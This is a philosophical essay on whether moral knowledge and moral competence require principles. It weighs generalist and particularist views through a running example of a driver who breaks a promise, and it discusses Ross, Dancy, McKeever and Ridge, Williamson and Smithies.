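# Whether moral knowledge and competence require moral principles

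## Moral verdicts, principles and what it means to need them

Moral generalists and moral particularists disagree about how far morality depends on general principles. Generalists give principles such as "keep your promises" a fundamental role, either in making acts right or wrong or in enabling people to tell right acts from wrong ones. Particularists deny that principles have this role, though many would keep a few as reminders. The modern dispute took shape in the late twentieth century, though its origins are much older. Part of it concerns the fact that people often know that a particular act is wrong but cannot say what general truth makes it wrong. The two sides disagree about whether this knowledge, or the ability to judge the next case well, still depends on some grasp of a principle.

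Suppose a driver promises to bring a rural clinic a box of medicine by nightfall, but never arrives. Breaking the promise seems wrong. Then we learn that he turned back to take an injured cyclist to hospital, who would otherwise have died, and breaking it seems right. But when we also learn that the clinic had warned him that twelve patients would die that night without the medicine, and that all twelve did, it seems wrong again.

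Each of these judgments is a verdict, meaning a judgment that a particular act, real or imagined, is right, wrong or permissible, all things considered. If all three verdicts are about one act, the second corrects the first and the third corrects the second. But they can all be true if they are about three different drivers, each in a situation with no relevant facts beyond those the story has given by that stage. Most people easily follow how the verdict changes with each new fact, but few could produce on demand a rule that yields all three verdicts.

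### What counts as a principle

A moral principle, in the sense that matters to this dispute, is a general statement that links features of acts to their moral status and helps to explain that status. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, explains that this excludes mere summaries of past cases, which have no bearing on what would be true if someone broke a promise tomorrow. It also excludes "Murder is wrong" if "murder" just means wrongful killing, since neither side would dispute that. And a principle has to mention the features that bear directly on the act's status and leave out those that merely accompany them. Particularists can accept rules of thumb that don't meet these conditions.

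An exceptionless principle holds in every possible case, with all its conditions written in. The cyclist is a counterexample to "Breaking a promise is wrong", and the twelve patients are a counterexample to "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves a life". "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves more lives than it ends" fits all three stages, but it also has an apparent counterexample. Suppose that no patients were at risk, that there were two injured cyclists, and that the driver could get them to hospital in time only by running down a pedestrian who blocked the road. Breaking the promise would then save two lives and end one, and to many people it would still seem wrong. For any list of features that supposedly settles the verdict, someone can think of a further feature that would reverse it. Richard Holton calls this the supersession argument in *Particularism and Moral Theory*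 (Cullity and Holton 2002). Philosophers disagree about whether the list of such features ever ends.

Hedged principles hold normally, or other things equal, and do not list their exceptions. They risk being empty. As Väyrynen points out, "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" explains nothing if it amounts to "breaking promises is wrong, except when it is not". Holton proposes one way to give the hedge content. He starts from the fact that adding a premise to a valid deductive argument never makes it invalid. So if "he broke a promise, therefore he acted wrongly" fails when we add the cyclist, either it was never valid or, if its premises included an unhedged principle against promise-breaking, that principle was false. Holton therefore writes a clause, "That's it", into the principle and adds it as a separate premise. It means that no further true principle and set of facts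 supersedes the ones already in the argument. When we add the cyclist, the argument remains valid, but the "That's it" premise turns out to be false. Holton concedes that the clause may look trivial. It also requires the judge to know that nothing relevant is missing, which is a lot to know.

A contributory principle is more modest, stating only that a feature counts for or against an act, and other features may outweigh it. The classic source is W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He should break the promise, but it still counts for something. He will feel some compunction, and he owes it to his friend to make up for the breach. Ross called the duty to keep a promise a "prima facie duty", and apologised for the phrase because it suggests a duty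 that exists only at first glance. He meant something real that other duties can outweigh, much as gravity still pulls on a body that other forces are pushing elsewhere.

Contributory principles easily account for the driver's case. His promise counts against turning back at every stage, but the cyclist's life outweighs it at the second, and the twelve lives tip the balance again at the third. But the principles do not provide a way to weigh these considerations against each other. Ross thought that no general rules for doing so exist, and he did not think that adding up benefits was enough either. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and some other act would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross denied that the extra unit would release anyone from the promise.

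Principles also serve different purposes. Some are standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and others are guides, which help someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice but explains very little. A guide can be useful because it oversimplifies. Using one need not be mechanical, since someone still has to judge whether it applies. Väyrynen illustrates this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, asking whether it covers a jeep that serves as a war memorial.

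### Holism and supervenience

In the driver's case one consideration outweighs another. The holism of reasons is the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. If the clinic had extracted the promise by threats, a holist would probably hold that the promise gave the driver no reason, so there was nothing to outweigh. Holists call the threat a "disabler", a fact that stops something else from being a reason. They believe the same of reasons outside morality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, observes that an object's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but is a reason to believe that it is blue for someone who has taken a drug that swaps the two colours. Holism does not by itself rule out principles. In Holton's example, alkaline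 material helps an acid compost heap and harms an alkaline one, so its value depends on context, but a gardener can still write down a finite set of rules for managing the heap.

Generalists and particularists also both accept supervenience, the thesis that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or their worlds, differ in some non-moral way. This seems at first to prove the generalist right. If the driver acted wrongly, then a second driver whose act and whole world matched his in every non-moral detail also acted wrongly. So if N1 is a complete non-moral description of the driver's act and its world, any act that fits N1 is wrong. Joining N1 with the matching descriptions of every other possible wrong act produces a general statement with no exceptions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* puts roughly this way: for every act x, if x is N1 or N2 or N3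 and so on, then x is wrong. Everyone who accepts supervenience and thinks that some acts are wrong has to accept that this statement is true.

Neither side counts this statement as a principle. N1 includes the colour of the van and the position of every star, almost none of which bears on why the act was wrong, so the statement explains nothing. It may also be too long for a human being to think. Holton concludes that particularists should deny that any finite set of finite principles captures every moral truth. They cannot deny that some set of statements does, because an infinite list of acts with their verdicts would. Generalists who start from supervenience accept that they need a further argument that the Ns have something in common which people can grasp.

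### Making acts wrong and knowing that they are wrong

Two questions about principles are easily confused. The metaphysical one is whether principles make acts right or wrong, or are at least part of the explanation of why they are. Generalists disagree about this. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's longer entry attributes to Gideon Rosen and David Enoch, a moral principle is part of what makes the driver's act wrong, much as a statute is part of what makes parking on a certain street illegal. On Selim Berker's view, the deaths and the broken promise alone make the act wrong, and the principle only identifies the kinds of fact that make it so.

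The epistemic question is whether a person needs some grasp of a moral principle to know, or justifiably believe, a moral verdict, such as that the driver acted wrongly. Epistemic generalists think so, and epistemic particularists deny it.

An answer to one question does not settle the other. A utilitarian may hold that a single principle, to produce the most happiness, makes every right act right, and also that ordinary people do better if they never think about it. Some utilitarians have held that, by the principle's own standard, people should reject it. It is at least coherent to think, conversely, that particular facts alone make acts wrong, but that creatures with limited time and attention need generalizations to detect the wrongness. The two questions are connected in one way, because nobody can know a principle that is not true. An argument that there are no true moral principles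 would therefore either count against epistemic generalism as well or force its defenders to deny that we have moral knowledge.

### Three meanings of "require"

The claim that moral knowledge requires principles is still ambiguous. It may mean only that true principles must exist. A child who catches a ball depends on falling bodies behaving regularly, but doesn't need to know any physics. Similarly, a person's sense of right and wrong might work only because morality has a regular structure, even if she knows nothing about that structure.

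Needing principles may mean, more strongly, that the judge must grasp one. A person can grasp a principle without being able to state it. Native speakers, for example, hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but usually cannot give the rule. Many linguists credit them with tacit knowledge of the rule, which is knowledge that guides their judgments even though they may be unable to put it into words.

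Or it may mean that the judge must use the principle, reasoning from "acts of this kind are wrong" and "this is an act of this kind" to the verdict. Someone can grasp a principle without using it this way. For example, she can grasp *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", and reason well because she does, without ever treating the rule as a premise.

A person can use a true principle only if they grasp it, and can grasp it only if it exists. But a principle can exist without being grasped, and a person can grasp one without using it. So even if people rarely consult principles before they judge, that is evidence only against the claim about use, not the claims about grasp and existence. Väyrynen makes the related point that many generalists admit that some people deliberate without principles, many particularists admit that some people deliberate with them,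 and the two sides disagree over whether these people can reliably reach correct verdicts.

Particularists have defended different claims. *Principled Ethics*, a 2006 book by the generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, distinguishes five versions of particularism, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Two concern existence (there are no true moral principles, or no good reason to believe in any), and another concerns use (we ought not to rely on them). A fourth is that no finite set of principles captures all moral truths. The fifth, which became Dancy's preferred version, is that the possibility of moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. "Supply" could refer to principles that exist or to principles that the thinker has in mind, and arguments for the claim on the first reading may not support it on the second.

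### One verdict and many

A person might know that this driver acted wrongly and still lack moral competence, which is the ability to reach correct verdicts reliably across many cases, including new ones. Practical wisdom is a high degree of moral competence that extends to unfamiliar situations. Leibowitz, in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, describes it similarly, as an ability to acquire moral knowledge in a wide range of situations. Knowing a single verdict and having moral competence might require principles to different degrees.

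Holton gives a precise form to one way in which they could come apart. Compare two claims:

- There is one finite set of true principles that, together with the non-moral facts, entails every true verdict.
- For every true verdict there is some finite set of true principles that, together with the non-moral facts, entails it.

The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Holton compares ethics to arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's work showed that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, although each truth follows from some set (trivially, if one may add the truth itself as an axiom). Holton rejects the first claim about ethics, accepts the second with the help of his "That's it" clause, and calls the position principled particularism. If he is right, a principle supports the verdict on the driver and every other verdict, but nobody could become wise by learning a complete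 set of principles, because no such set exists.

### The two sides

Particularists often describe Aristotle as a forerunner, though scholars dispute the claim. He held that generalizations in ethics are true only for the most part, and that judgment about particular cases depends on perception. Ross quoted the remark about perception when discussing how to weigh one duty against another, which his own rules did not cover.

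Ross's view is awkward for both camps. He thought we know the contributory principles as certainly as mathematical axioms, but that we come to know them through single cases. We see that keeping this promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and with maturity we grasp that this holds of promises as such, much as a child learns from pairs of matches that two and two make four. He was more cautious about overall verdicts than almost anyone in the later debate. He held that they are neither self-evident nor deducible from anything self-evident, and so are only probable opinion, whereas later writers on both sides mostly assume that we sometimes know them.

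R. M. Hare put principles at the centre of practical thought. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he analysed a decision as an argument whose major premise is a principle of conduct, such as never to say what is false, and whose minor premise describes what one would be doing. He allowed that the principle might in theory be absent. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) offered a rival picture, in which a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations demand of her, and "the deliverances of a reliable sensitivity are cases of knowledge". On this picture, trained moral perception takes the role Hare gave to the major premise. Dancy described the conclusions of his *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the mirror image of Hare's. His later work moved towards the more guarded claim that moral thought does not depend on principles, whether or not there are any.

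Generalists have raised three challenges to this picture, and the first concerns a single verdict. A bad act has some non-moral property that makes it bad, and anyone who judges it bad should think it has such a property. Zangwill calls this the because constraint in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*. If the driver acted wrongly because he left twelve people to die for the sake of one, then a person who knows this seems to know something general about how deaths bear on wrongness.

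The second challenge is about learning. An adolescent sees the point of tact for the first time in a particular case and is more tactful afterwards. A generalist can hold that she extracted a principle from the case and now applies it. Dancy answers that experience shows her what sort of thing to look out for and what sort of difference it can make, but not what difference it must make next time. He considers this challenge the hardest of the objections to particularism based on rationality. Väyrynen doubts that such modest information could make anyone's judgments reliable.

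The third concerns cases unlike any the judge has met. A person of practical wisdom gets these right too, more often than by chance. McKeever and Ridge argue that we can explain her success only if the considerations that can matter are finite in number and work in regular ways, and she has at least an implicit grasp of principles that cover them all.

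## Whether knowing that an act is wrong requires knowing a general connection

The because constraint gives generalists the beginnings of an argument about single verdicts. Take the driver at the last stage of his story, when the twelve patients die. If a person who knows that he acted wrongly has to know what made his act wrong, and could not have learned this from experience alone, then she seems to know something general. One can assemble the argument from Zangwill's constraint and some claims of McKeever and Ridge's:

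1. If the driver acted wrongly, some non-moral features of what he did made it wrong.
2. Anyone who knows first-hand that he acted wrongly knows that those features made it wrong.
3. Nobody can know this from experience alone, so part of the knowledge is a priori.
4. The a priori part is knowledge of a general connection between features of that kind and wrongness.

Therefore, anyone who knows first-hand that the driver acted wrongly knows a general connection between non-moral features and wrongness.

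Knowledge is a priori when it does not rest on experience, apart from any experience needed to understand the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* gives the usual example, that all bachelors are unmarried. By contrast, to know that all bachelors are untidy, someone would have to observe many bachelors or hear about them from people who had.

Premise 2 covers only first-hand knowledge because people can know second-hand that an act was wrong without knowing what made it wrong. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, imagines a trusted colleague who saw a job candidate behave obnoxiously but cannot say what he did because it is confidential. Many people would take her word for it. Similarly, a man who has found all his cousin's past schemes dishonest can infer by simple induction that the new one is wrong before he hears what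 it is. In both cases the knowledge derives from verdicts that somebody reached by considering the acts themselves. McKeever told Leibowitz that he is happy to allow that people can pass on moral knowledge by testimony.

### What the because constraint supports

Both sides can accept premise 1. Zangwill finds the same pattern wherever people apply norms. A car is illegally parked because of where and when someone left it, and a good coffee-maker is good because of something about it. Some facts, such as the fact that two and two make four, could not make a killing wrong. Zangwill thinks that whatever makes an act right or wrong always includes somebody's state of mind.

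The constraint supports less generality than one might expect. Zangwill points out that a person may think it wrong to cut up one person to save five, and wrong because it is an act of that kind, without having a view about which moral theory explains this. Features that make one act wrong also need not make every act with those features wrong. Suppose the driver had found a bomb in the box, big enough to destroy the clinic. Turning back would then have been right, although he would still have broken his promise and the twelve would still have died. The absence of a bomb in the original story does not make his act wrong, but the act is wrong only if there is no bomb. So a person who knows that the deaths made the driver's act wrong need not accept the principle that leaving twelve people to die for the sake of one is always wrong.

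Zangwill thinks that a verdict on one case has consequences for others. People argue from case to case. Someone who condemned the first driver should condemn a second who did the same, unless she can point to a difference. He says that the because constraint does not entail this, but that moral argument could not exist if no verdict had any bearing on the next case. He thinks this counts against extreme forms of particularism. The step to the second case is still risky, because some further fact about that case may defeat the verdict.

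### Which part of the knowledge is a priori

McKeever and Ridge supply premises 3 and 4. It is a contingent fact that the driver acted wrongly, since he might have driven on, but it does not seem that purely empirical investigation could discover this fact. They therefore argue that we learn from experience that the act had a certain feature, know a priori that any act with that feature must be wrong, and deduce the verdict. A surveyor does something similar when he measures a rectangular field at 30 metres by 40 and concludes that its area is 1,200 square metres. He needs a tape to find the lengths, but he can know without measuring anything that the area of any rectangle is its length times its width.

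The driver's story gives some support to premise 3, because readers can judge it even though it is invented. If they learned that it had really happened, they would gain no new reason to think that a driver who does this acts wrongly.

Dancy accepts premise 3 and rejects premise 4. He holds that what we know a priori is particular and contingent. His example is that a woman's distress is a reason to treat her gently. Given holism, it might have been no reason at all in different circumstances, so it is a contingent fact that it is one here. We can see and hear that she is distressed. But Dancy argues that when we have all the information of that kind, we still have to decide which aspects of the situation count as reasons and which way they count, and we cannot learn this through the senses. The knowledge has to be either a priori or empirical, so he concludes that it is a priori.

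The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Dancy's argument that a judge's moral conclusion about a new case is a priori. If she relies on past moral experience, her earlier conclusions were a priori, so the new one is too. If she does not, her conclusion cannot be empirical. The entry gives a counterexample to each step. Someone may add many pairs of even numbers, work out a priori each time that the sum is even, and then infer from this record that it always is. Her general conclusion is empirical although everything in the record was a priori. And someone who sees that a traffic light is red relies on no past experience beyond what gave him the concepts, yet his knowledge is empirical. Dancy would have to explain why recognising that distress is a reason differs from recognising that a light is red.

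McKeever and Ridge doubt that anyone could know a priori the contingent facts Dancy has in mind. They allow that people may know some contingent truths a priori, but they do not think such cases help the particularist. A standard example is "I am here now". I might have been somewhere else, yet I can't think this thought falsely, because of how the words "I", "here" and "now" work. The meaning of "distress" does not similarly guarantee that this woman's distress is a reason. Dancy had also suggested that moral knowledge depends on experience only negatively, but McKeever and Ridge do not think this distinction supports him enough. Dancy replied in *Are basic moral facts both contingent and a priori?* (2008). Leibowitz defends particularism but finds McKeever and Ridge's criticism compelling.

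Dancy's position may be easier to accept if what the judge knows a priori is a conditional. Suppose she puts everything she knows about the woman into the "if" clause: if someone is in a situation exactly like this, her distress is a reason to treat her gently. The judge could know this without knowing whether anyone is in that situation, just as readers can judge an invented driver. If the clause included everything that matters, supervenience would make the conditional a necessary truth, as McKeever and Ridge wanted, but the conditional may be far too specific to be a principle.

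### Leibowitz's two alternatives

Leibowitz offers particularists two other candidates for the a priori part. The first is a normic statement, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. "Tigers have tails" is true even though some tigers have lost theirs, and "lying is wrong-making" may similarly be true even though some lies are no worse for being lies. Leibowitz suggests that we could know such statements a priori, perhaps because they are self-evident. He observes that it is fairly easy to imagine a case in which keeping a promise does nothing to make an act right, but much harder to imagine one which shows that keeping promises is not *normally* right-making. Nobody can deduce a verdict from such a statement, but it might still help to explain how someone knows that verdict.

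This rescues particularism as Leibowitz defines it, since he takes particularists to reject only the need for exceptionless principles. It does not rescue epistemic particularism in the broader sense, because "lying is wrong-making" is a hedged principle, and anyone whose moral knowledge depends on it must grasp that principle. A particularist could avoid conceding this by reading the statement as a rough statistical generalization, as the philosopher Margaret Little reads "lying is wrong". She compares it to telling learner drivers never to slam on the brakes, which is good advice on crowded highways and bad advice in a *Mad Max* film. But we know such generalizations partly from earlier verdicts, so they cannot be what makes first-hand knowledge of verdicts possible.

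Leibowitz's other candidate is the necessary truth that supervenience guarantees for each right act, namely that any act exactly like it, in a world exactly like its own, is also right. He admits that nobody can use such truths to decide whether an act is right, but replies that McKeever and Ridge have not produced any exceptionless principles that we know and can use, so neither side has an advantage.

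That reply is less convincing than his first proposal. McKeever and Ridge can say that a wise person has internalised principles that philosophers have yet to write down, but nobody has internalised a complete description of a world. Knowing the general thesis of supervenience would not help us judge the driver either, since it implies only that if he acted wrongly, so did his exact duplicate. A person could be certain of that without knowing whether the driver acted wrongly.

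### Could the knowledge be empirical?

Particularists might do better to reject premise 3. Werner, in *Seeing What's Right and Wrong*, holds that perceptual experience gives us access to moral properties, and Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, describes the appeal of treating moral knowledge as a kind of empirical knowledge. *A critique of a priori moral knowledge* defends the weaker thesis that people can ascertain the content of some moral propositions only with the help of empirical information.

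But a general connection might be empirical too. Cornell realists think that moral properties are natural properties and that we observe them much as physicists observe particles. An experienced physicist can see the track of a positron in a cloud chamber without consciously inferring anything, but only because she knows some physics. Similarly, people who saw the photographs of prisoners at Abu Ghraib judged immediately that the treatment was wrong. Cornell realists count that judgment as an observation, and think it depends on a moral theory that the observer already holds. The theory and the observations support each other, and neither is a priori. If this is right, premise 3 is false, but the observer still needs general moral beliefs to see that the act is wrong. The generalist's conclusion therefore depends less on the a priori claim than the argument suggests.

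### Knowing that an act is wrong and knowing why

Zangwill himself gives a reason to be cautious about premise 2 when he warns against confusing the metaphysical ground of a moral fact with a person's grounds for believing it. The because constraint concerns the metaphysical ground, so it does not follow that the feature a judge has in mind is her evidence, or that it is what makes the act wrong. Suppose two neighbours condemn the driver. One thinks that the twelve deaths alone made his act wrong, and the other thinks that the deaths and the promise together did. At most one of them has the whole basis right, but it would be harsh to deny that the other knows the driver acted wrongly.

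Leibowitz develops the point by comparing moral knowledge with knowledge of other people's minds. He lists four ordinary answers to the question of how John knows that his friend Jim is distressed, and four similar answers to how Jane knows that an act is right.

| How John knows that Jim is distressed | How Jane knows that the act is right |
|---|---|
| He knows that Jim has had disturbing news. | She knows that it is a compassionate act. |
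| He noticed that Jim was restless and unfocused. | She examined the situation carefully and understands what is at stake. |
| He is a very sensitive person. | She is a very sensitive, caring or responsible person. |
| Bill, who is extremely reliable about such matters, told him. | Berta, who is extremely reliable about such matters, told her. |

The explanation of Jim's distress can differ from the explanation of how John knows about it. A state of Jim's brain may explain the distress, but John knows nothing about Jim's brain. Jim's restlessness explains how John knows, but not why Jim is distressed. The disturbing news may explain both. Leibowitz thinks the same is true of Jane. The act's compassion may explain both why it is right and how she knows that it is, but her sensitivity explains only how she knows. Premise 2 would require everyone who judges an act first-hand to know what explains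 its moral status, but Leibowitz thinks this is just one way of knowing a verdict.

The comparison is weakest where it relies on symptoms. Jim's distress causes his restlessness, whereas Leibowitz concedes that rightness may not cause anything. If it doesn't, nobody can recognise a right act by the effects of its rightness, and the features Jane examines carefully must largely be those that make the act right. Williamson, by contrast, argues that an act's wrongness may cause people to believe that it is wrong. It may even be a better candidate for the cause than the detailed physical facts, because people would still have formed the belief if those facts had been slightly different.

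A critic might also say that Leibowitz's explanations satisfy us only because we silently supply a missing principle, such as that compassionate acts are right. Leibowitz replies that no known exceptionless principle would complete them, and that a good explanation need not entail what it explains. This is a fair answer to McKeever and Ridge, but we could still be supplying a hedged principle. The explanation "she is a very sensitive person" also doesn't specify what her sensitivity consists in, so a generalist can accept it and add that she is sensitive because she tacitly grasps principles.

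### Recognising wrongness

Williamson says more about what such sensitivity might be. In his first example, someone learns from reliable news reports that a man called Alex has been poisoned, and judges that the poisoning was wrong and that it was premeditated. She reaches neither conclusion by conscious steps, though she could cite facts in support of each. Williamson attributes both judgments to recognitional capacities, like those people use to recognise types of furniture, or to tell hasty behaviour from leisurely and cruel from kind. An expert chess player can similarly see that a position is a win for Black. These judgments rest on evidence but do not require a principle as a premise.

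He contrasts this with the view that the judge deduces her verdict from a non-moral description of the poisoning and the principle that anything fitting that description is wrong. We are not aware of making such deductions, and we are usually more confident of the verdict than of the principle. A principle simple enough for ordinary people to use will probably have exceptions. For instance, poisoning Hitler in 1939 would not have been wrong.

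Williamson's main objection concerns how anyone could know the principle that whatever is D is wrong. The most basic way to verify it is to suppose that some unspecified act is D and judge, under that supposition, that the act is wrong. But this uses the same ability to apply "wrong" to a case that the principle was meant to explain. Deriving the principle from deeper ones raises the same problem for those, supporting it by induction requires verdicts on further cases, and hedging it does not remove the difficulty. If every application of "wrong" depended on an earlier one, nobody could start applying it. Williamson does not think recognising a face leads to such a regress, because none of the neural processes involved is itself a recognition as complex as the one it helps to produce.

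This is a strong objection to the claim that every verdict rests on a principle as a premise. Williamson allows that people can later formulate principles, test them against cases and even use them to correct a biased capacity. He gives less reason to reject the claim that the capacity involves a tacit grasp of a principle. The processes behind a recognitional capacity are hidden from the person who has it, and his argument doesn't rule out that some of them might amount to such a grasp.

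### Deducing wrongness without a principle

Smithies, in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, agrees that we can know verdicts without first knowing principles, but thinks we infer those verdicts. His main example, from Gilbert Harman, is a group of teenagers torturing a cat for fun. Smithies argues that one can deduce that they are acting wrongly from the premise that they are doing this, with no principle as a second premise. This contradicts Hume's Law, the doctrine that nobody can infer an "ought" from an "is".

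He supports this with a case in which the non-moral knowledge is lost. If a trusted expert tells you, falsely, that the teenagers are only acting in a play, you no longer know that they are torturing a cat, or that they are doing anything wrong. Smithies thinks that inference explains this dependence. The inference may be automatic, as when someone sees a neighbour's car in the drive and at once concludes that she is at home. The cat example is good evidence that moral knowledge depends on non-moral knowledge, but weaker evidence that the dependence is deductive. Williamson also holds that recognition draws on evidence, and someone who recognises that an act is wrong may lose that knowledge if they lose the evidence.

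The premise also has to entail the conclusion, and "my friend has broken a promise" does not entail that he has done something wrong, since he might have been rescuing a drowning toddler. If we add that he had no good enough reason, the premise becomes a moral one. If we instead try to rule out every possible excuse in non-moral terms, the list is endless. Smithies replies that we know endlessly many things without listing them. He knows that his office contains no elephants, gorillas, waterfalls or black holes, and he can know in the same way that his friend was not rescuing a toddler or placating an evil demon.

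The office example shows that a finite person can know that no excuse on an endless list applies, but not how she knows what belongs on the list. The friend was not rescuing a toddler or wearing a green hat, but only the first of these matters. Smithies himself says he is surely aware that breaking the promise is wrong only if his friend isn't rescuing toddlers. A generalist could reply that someone who can pick out excuses in an open-ended range of cases already has some grasp of a principle about promises.

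Smithies also has to say what kind of entailment he means. Logical entailment is too narrow, because "this is red" does not logically entail "this is coloured", though anyone can deduce the second from the first. Metaphysical necessity is too broad. Water necessarily contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew that his glass contained water could not have deduced from this that it contained oxygen. Smithies doubts that the entailment could rest on the meanings of moral words, since the philosopher John Mackie understood them and still denied that anything was wrong. He settles on evidential entailment, which holds between two claims when no possible evidence could make the first more probable than the second. On his view, the facts about the cat evidentially entail that torturing it is wrong. He offers no independent test for when one claim evidentially entails another, and defends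 the relation mainly by what it would explain.

Hard cases challenge this. Two people may know all the relevant non-moral facts about the execution of Saddam Hussein and still disagree about whether it was permissible. Smithies says that both are in a position to know the answer, but that knowing it requires a competent deduction, and people's competence is limited. He takes competence to be, roughly, a disposition to draw a conclusion from a premise, where the disposition would not easily operate unless the premise entailed the conclusion. Like Williamson, he explains knowledge of verdicts by a reliable ability to get from non-moral information to a verdict, but they differ over whether to call that step inference.

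Smithies also explains where general knowledge comes from. Someone who can deduce that these teenagers are acting wrongly can also suppose that an arbitrary person is torturing a cat for fun, deduce that this person is acting wrongly, and conclude that anyone who tortures a cat for fun acts wrongly. She now knows a principle a priori, but she did not need it for the original verdict. For breaking a promise, the supposition would have to exclude endlessly many excuses, so the resulting generalization might be too long to state.

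### What depends on premise 2

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If a judge has to know that leaving twelve people to die for the sake of one made the driver's act wrong, then, as Zangwill says, she has to treat the next such act as wrong too unless she can find a difference. This commitment comes close to a grasp of a hedged principle, and it hardly matters whether her knowledge is a priori. But the cases of the neighbours, of John and Jane and of the chess player suggest that premise 2 is too strong. A more plausible version requires only that the judge respond to the features that made the act wrong, whether or not she knows that they did.

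With that version, the argument no longer shows that she must know a general connection, but it still shows that judging this one case correctly is not enough for knowledge. If she would have excused the driver had his van been blue, she does not know that he acted wrongly, even if the van was white and her verdict is correct. Her verdict has to stay the same when irrelevant details change, and it has to be able to change when she learns about a bomb in the box. Whether someone who responds in this way thereby tacitly grasps a principle depends on what tacit knowledge is, which none of the four premises settles.

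## Whether judging unfamiliar situations reliably requires a complete set of principles

Someone might respond to the right features of the driver's act and still be at a loss in a foreign country or a new profession. A practically wise person copes better, and McKeever and Ridge's main argument in *Principled Ethics* depends on explaining how. They first argue that nobody with limited information could know a moral verdict unless there were hedged principles. They then argue that the best explanation of how wise people judge new situations is that such people have internalised a finite set of exceptionless principles.

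### From single verdicts to hedged principles

People usually judge acts knowing very little about them. A reader of the driver's story knows about a promise, an injured cyclist and twelve patients, but nothing about the driver's marriage or the clinic's finances. McKeever and Ridge think that so little information could justify a verdict only if it had some general connection with wrongness, other things being equal.

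Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, reconstructs how they arrive at such a principle. If the reader knows that the driver acted wrongly, the facts that bear on the verdict must be few enough for her to take in, since a relevant fact that she had missed would undermine her claim to know. So she could in principle list them. If reasons always counted the same way, any act with the listed features would be wrong when no other reasons were present. But McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument, so they need a further clause. The result is roughly this:

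> Any act with the listed features is wrong if no other moral reasons are present and nothing about the situation stops those features from counting as they do here.

They call this kind of hedged principle a default principle.

No one can construct the principle this way until the reader knows the verdict. So the construction shows at most that a principle exists for each known verdict, not that the reader grasped it before judging. Leibowitz doubts that it is a genuine principle, because it seems to add little to supervenience. This is a little unfair, since the default principle picks out the few features that matter and omits irrelevant ones, such as the positions of the stars. But the hedge leaves unspecified most of what we would want to know. A particularist who accepts the because constraint already agrees that if an act with the listed features is not wrong, something must explain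 why.

Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, doubts that beliefs based on limited information need principles to support them. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans, and no others, may be justified in believing that all swans are white. It is far from clear that this justification depends on a true principle that if you have seen a hundred white swans then, other things being equal, all swans are white. Schroeder presumes that McKeever and Ridge would distinguish this from the moral case, but he is not sure how. One difference is that they start from moral knowledge, whereas the belief about swans can be justified even though it is false. This difference may save their claim that hedged principles exist, but not the claim that nobody could be justified in believing a moral verdict without them.

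### The wise judge's checklist

Hedged principles may not help much in an unfamiliar place. A traveller who knows that an act's being pleasant counts as a reason to do it, unless something explains why it doesn't, still has to recognise the exceptions. If the possible exceptions were unlimited, she could never finish checking for them. McKeever and Ridge conclude that the possible reasons, and the conditions that can defeat them, are finite and fairly few. In their view, a wise person has internalised "a finite and manageable set of non-hedged moral principles" that covers all of morality.

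They give an example of such a set, without endorsing it. Pleasure is a reason for an act if and only if it is not sadistic, and pain is always a reason against. An act is right if no alternative produces a greater balance of reason-giving pleasure over pain, and otherwise it is wrong. These few rules settle every possible case, even though pleasure is a reason in only some of them. Anyone who had internalised them could judge acts in any society, provided she could find out how much pleasure and pain each act would cause and whether the pleasure was sadistic.

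If the true principles are more complicated, she will have more to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a funny remark to show the different things that can affect a reason. That the remark is funny may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an "enabler". If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it. If the mood is too sombre, the humour is an especially strong reason, so the mood is an "intensifier". An "attenuator" weakens a reason.

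According to McKeever and Ridge, a wise person "already knows and indeed can articulate" all such considerations. Leibowitz describes the resulting procedure as a mental checklist. Applied to the driver, it might go like this:

1. She goes through every kind of fact that can be a reason, and finds a promise, a cyclist's life and twelve patients' lives.
2. She goes through everything that can enable or disable those reasons. She asks whether the clinic extracted the promise by threats, and whether the driver could still have got there, since nobody has a reason to do what he cannot do. If enablers and disablers can themselves be disabled, she needs a list for that too.
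3. She goes through the intensifiers and attenuators. Perhaps the driver had told a colleague who offered to make the delivery not to bother, which might strengthen his reason to go on.
4. She finds an exceptionless principle that says how reasons of these strengths balance out, and deduces the verdict from it.

Ross would have rejected the last step, since he thought that no general rules for weighing duties exist. Selim Berker gives generalists some support by arguing that if no finite rule leads from the reasons in a situation to a verdict, we no longer understand what it means for a reason to count in favour of an act. Particularists would then have to accept such a rule or stop talking about reasons.

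The first step requires the list of possible reasons to be finite, and there is a simple argument that it is not. If someone has promised to buy a friend a plaid cap, the fact that a cap is plaid seems to be a reason to buy it, and a different promise could make any other fact a reason. McKeever and Ridge reply that the only reason here is the promise, since the plaid pattern adds no weight of its own. Daniel Star, who reviewed their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the pattern could get its weight from the promise. He suggests that people often respond to such derivative reasons without knowing the basic ones. For example, they might object to deception when what counts against it is the undeserved pain it causes. This suggests that people can judge well without knowing the basic reasons, though it does not add to the list of them.

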